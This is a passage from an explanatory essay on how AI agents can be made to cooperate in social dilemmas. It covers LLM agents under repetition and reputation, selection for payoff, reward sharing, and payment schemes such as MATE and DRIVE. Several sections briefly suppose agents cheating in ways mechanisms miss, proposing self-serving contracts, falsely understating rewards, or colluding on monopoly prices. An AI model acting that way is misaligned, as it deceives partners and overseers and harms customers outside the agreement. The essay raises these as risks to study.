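The average score under repetition was 0.59, but it fell to 0.32 when partners changed every round and players could see each other's past games. It fell to 0.23 when players saw fuller records, even though players need these records to recognise justified punishment.

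The models punished defection but didn't reward cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

A longer expected future didn't help either. When the models saw only their partner's past games, their average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. Cooperation should have become more attractive, because a good reputation would be useful for longer.

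The comparison somewhat favors repetition over reputation. Two cooperative models that play each other repeatedly can do well together whatever the other models do. When partners change, a few defectors can give many players a bad record, because players who retaliate against them are also recorded as defectors.

### Selection for individual payoff

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most. The six models started each game with equal shares. At each of 1,000 steps, the researchers multiplied every model's share by e raised to 0.1 times its payoff, then rescaled the shares to add up to 1. If one model earns 1 point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's therefore grows by about 10% per step.

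Without a mechanism, selection removed the most cooperative models, and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the average rose almost to 1. In the public goods game with repetition, for example, it rose from 0.33 to 0.99. Selection for individual payoff favours cooperation once cooperating is the more profitable strategy. Tewolde and colleagues didn't run this test for reputation, because payoffs under reputation depend on the whole changing group and not on fixed match-ups.

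These agents were prompted and selected, not trained by gradient descent. Selection could change how common each of the six models was but couldn't produce new strategies. A model trained on its own payoff might learn to propose contracts that look fair but favour itself, or to cheat in ways the mechanism doesn't detect. The near-perfect scores therefore don't show that the mechanisms would withstand a partner trained to exploit them.

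### Sharing rewards

Contracts and mediators have to specify what counts as defection, which can be difficult in a complicated game. Agents can avoid this by agreeing to share their rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, consider agents that each keep a fraction s of their reward and divide the rest equally among the others. With n agents, agent i ends up with

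s · Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · (the sum of the other agents' rewards),

where Rᵢ is its original reward. The *self-interest level*, s*, is the largest fraction each agent can keep while cooperation remains the better choice for everyone. At s = 1/n, every agent receives an equal share of the total.

In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two cooperators still get 3 each and two defectors 1 each, because they exchange equal amounts. A player who defects alone keeps 5s, and the partner receives 5(1 − s).

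- Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 > 5s, or s < 0.6.
- Against a defector, cooperating is better if 5(1 − s) > 1, or s < 0.8.

The self-interest level is therefore 0.6. At exactly 0.6, defecting against a cooperator earns the same as cooperating, so each player has to give away slightly more than 40% of its reward for cooperating to earn more. If each player keeps a fraction s of its reward, sharing has the same effect in this game as a contract with a payment of 5(1 − s). Keeping 70% is equivalent to a payment of 1.5, which leaves a game of Chicken, and keeping 50% is equivalent to a payment of 2.5, which solves the dilemma.

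With Trust-and-Split's average payoffs, the self-interest level is about 0.91, so agents need to share only a little over 9% of their rewards. The more cooperating benefits the partner relative to what the cooperator gives up, the less agents need to share.

Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level in two games with seven agents. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back more slowly as fewer remain, and a patch never recovers once agents have picked all its apples. In Clean Up, as in CleanUp-lite, apples grow only if some agents clean a polluted river. The researchers first trained the agents only on their own rewards, starting with a single player and adding others one at a time. They then lowered s in stages to see when these selfish agents would start to cooperate.

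In Commons Harvest, the total reward was 295 when agents kept 33% of their own reward (s = 0.33) and 540 when they kept 29%. Sharing more didn't raise it further, so Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between those two values. For Clean Up, they estimated a level of 0.25 to 0.29. Even an agent that keeps 29% gives its own reward about two and a half times the weight of any one other agent's. In one run of Clean Up, an agent learned to clean full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others collected.

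Sharing more than necessary can make learning harder. If every agent receives the same share of the total, it is difficult to tell whose actions raised it, and some agents may stop contributing. In a separate test that started with agents trained alone, the agents performed better in both games at the estimated self-interest level than with equal shares. Willis and colleagues used only five runs for each setting, so the estimates could change with more runs.

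Sharing rewards didn't improve the results in another game, in which mushrooms reward either the eater or the whole group. Even without sharing, agents gained by eating the mushrooms that helped the group, because more of that kind then grew. Agents that trained in the full group from the start didn't learn this. Agents can therefore get low payoffs because they fail to learn, even when their interests don't conflict.

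### Training on the sum

A developer can also share rewards during training only. Piche and colleagues trained their cooperative Trust-and-Split agents this way, rewarding each agent with the sum of both payoffs, which gives the same incentives as equal shares. These agents did almost as well as possible with each other but badly against greedy agents.

Agents rewarded for the shared total have no reason to retaliate, because that would lower the total. If a greedy partner has the advantage, claiming all the coins in response cuts the total from 100 points to 55.

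Developers then face a prisoner's dilemma with each other when they choose how to train their agents. The table shows the payoff to the agent in each row.

| | Partner trained on the sum | Partner trained on its own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on the sum** | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| **Trained on its own payoff** | 50.6 | 27.5 |

A developer earns more by training its agent on the agent's own payoff, whatever the other developer does. Sharing rewards in training changes what an agent learns to do but not what its partner gains by exploiting it. Changing that gain requires real transfers. If the agents exchanged half their points after each round, a greedy agent and a cooperative one would each get about 34, which is less than the 49.9 the greedy agent could have earned by cooperating.

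Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment agents did worse than agents trained on the sum of rewards when each type played its own copies, but better against greedy agents. Training on the sum therefore earns an agent more only if it meets copies of itself at least about half the time and greedy agents the rest of the time.

In the trust game, even two agents trained on the sum might not return any money, because keeping it doesn't change the total.

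### Payments between learners

Agents can also pay each other while they learn. In MATE, a method that Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, use for comparison, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x, which count as reward. Two cooperators receive 2x extra each. If only one player defects, it loses x and the cooperator gains x. Cooperation is then the better choice if

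x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a token worth 1 is enough. If all the payoffs become ten times larger, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the token has to be worth 10. With a token worth 1, a player would get 49 for defecting against a cooperator and only 32 for cooperating. Payoffs can change like this when a sensor wears out, demand rises or a developer revises the reward function. A contract with a fixed payment has the same weakness.

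Rescaling the rewards before each update doesn't help. Altmann and colleagues explain in a shorter account of the work that rescaling keeps the size of the updates steady but doesn't change the ratio of payment to reward. Methods that learn how much to pay can fail in the same way, because their payments may not grow with the rewards. If rewards shrink instead, a fixed payment can outweigh the rewards from the task itself.

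Altmann and colleagues developed DRIVE, which calculates payments between agents from their rewards. If an agent did at least as well as it expected, it reports its reward to its partner. The partner subtracts this from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the partner subtracts it from its own.

Suppose Bill keeps defecting against Rose, so that he gets 5 each round and her average falls to 0. The difference is 0 − 5 = −5, which leaves Bill with 0 and Rose with 5. The payoffs for exploiting and being exploited are now swapped, so cooperation is better whatever the partner does. If all the payoffs become ten times larger, so does the payment.

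DRIVE deters an occasional defection much less than repeated exploitation. If Rose usually cooperates with Bill and averages 3, the difference after Bill defects once is only about −2, so he ends up with about 3 points, the same as for cooperating. Altmann and colleagues' proof that cooperation is dominant therefore applies to repeated exploitation, after the partner's average has fallen.

They tested DRIVE in the prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game and a harvesting game with 12 agents, with 20 runs of each. When rewards stayed constant, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in the Coin Game and the harvesting game. The researchers then made rewards grow steadily, shrink, jump in steps or oscillate. DRIVE maintained cooperation in all four cases, apart from brief drops when the oscillating rewards came close to zero. MATE became much less cooperative in nearly every case, and was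 sometimes less cooperative than naive learners.

The comparison put MATE at a disadvantage. Its token was worth 1, exactly the minimum for the original prisoner's dilemma, so any increase in rewards made it too small. When rewards grew steadily, they reached five times their original size, so a token worth 5 would have been large enough throughout. A designer who knows roughly how far rewards might drift can therefore set a large enough token in advance, though DRIVE doesn't require knowing this.

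DRIVE depends on honest reports instead. An agent that understates its average reward receives a larger payment, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false responses could undermine cooperation. An agent can also avoid the penalty for defecting by not reporting its reward. Altmann and colleagues argue that this brings no stable advantage, because the agent gives up the benefits of the exchange. But the exchange transfers nothing between two cooperators, so an agent in a two-player game gives up little. The more likely reason a silent defector would lose its advantage is that its partner, no longer compensated, learns to defect too.

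### Who can enforce the terms

All of these mechanisms except repetition need someone to run them. A contract needs someone to collect the payments, and a mediator has to keep to its plan. Reputation needs records that players can't fake. Shared rewards need a common designer or an advance commitment that the agents can't abandon. Without any of this, two agents from rival developers play the original game.

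In many cases, however, somebody can enforce the terms. A company that trains both agents can set both rewards. A marketplace can hold a deposit from each player and give it to the partner if that player defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the deposit has to be more than 2 points. The marketplace needs to know only the most an agent can gain by defecting and whether it defected, not how the agents learn.

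An enforcer can penalise a lie only if someone can verify it. In Trust-and-Split, both hands become public after each round, so a marketplace could check for lies and deter them with a deposit of slightly more than 10 points. But a buyer who falsely claims that $30 is the most it can pay may never have to reveal its real limit. In that case, a contract can make the buyer pay the agreed price but can't penalise the lie.

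Repetition needs no enforcer, and selection brought its average score to 0.99. Outside enforcement is therefore most useful when partners keep changing, which is also when the models cooperated least. Strangers often meet through a marketplace or another platform, which is well placed to keep records and hold deposits. The need for an enforcer is a stronger objection when there is no authority above the parties. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits to discourage overfishing, but a nation that had a good year could refuse to pay.

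An enforcer can also uphold agreements that harm people outside them. In the pricing game that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied, a firm gains about 0.07 by undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price. A contract that fined undercutting by slightly more than that would remove the gain, and customers would keep paying the monopoly price. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support such collusion, so whoever enforces contracts between agents also has to decide which ones to refuse.
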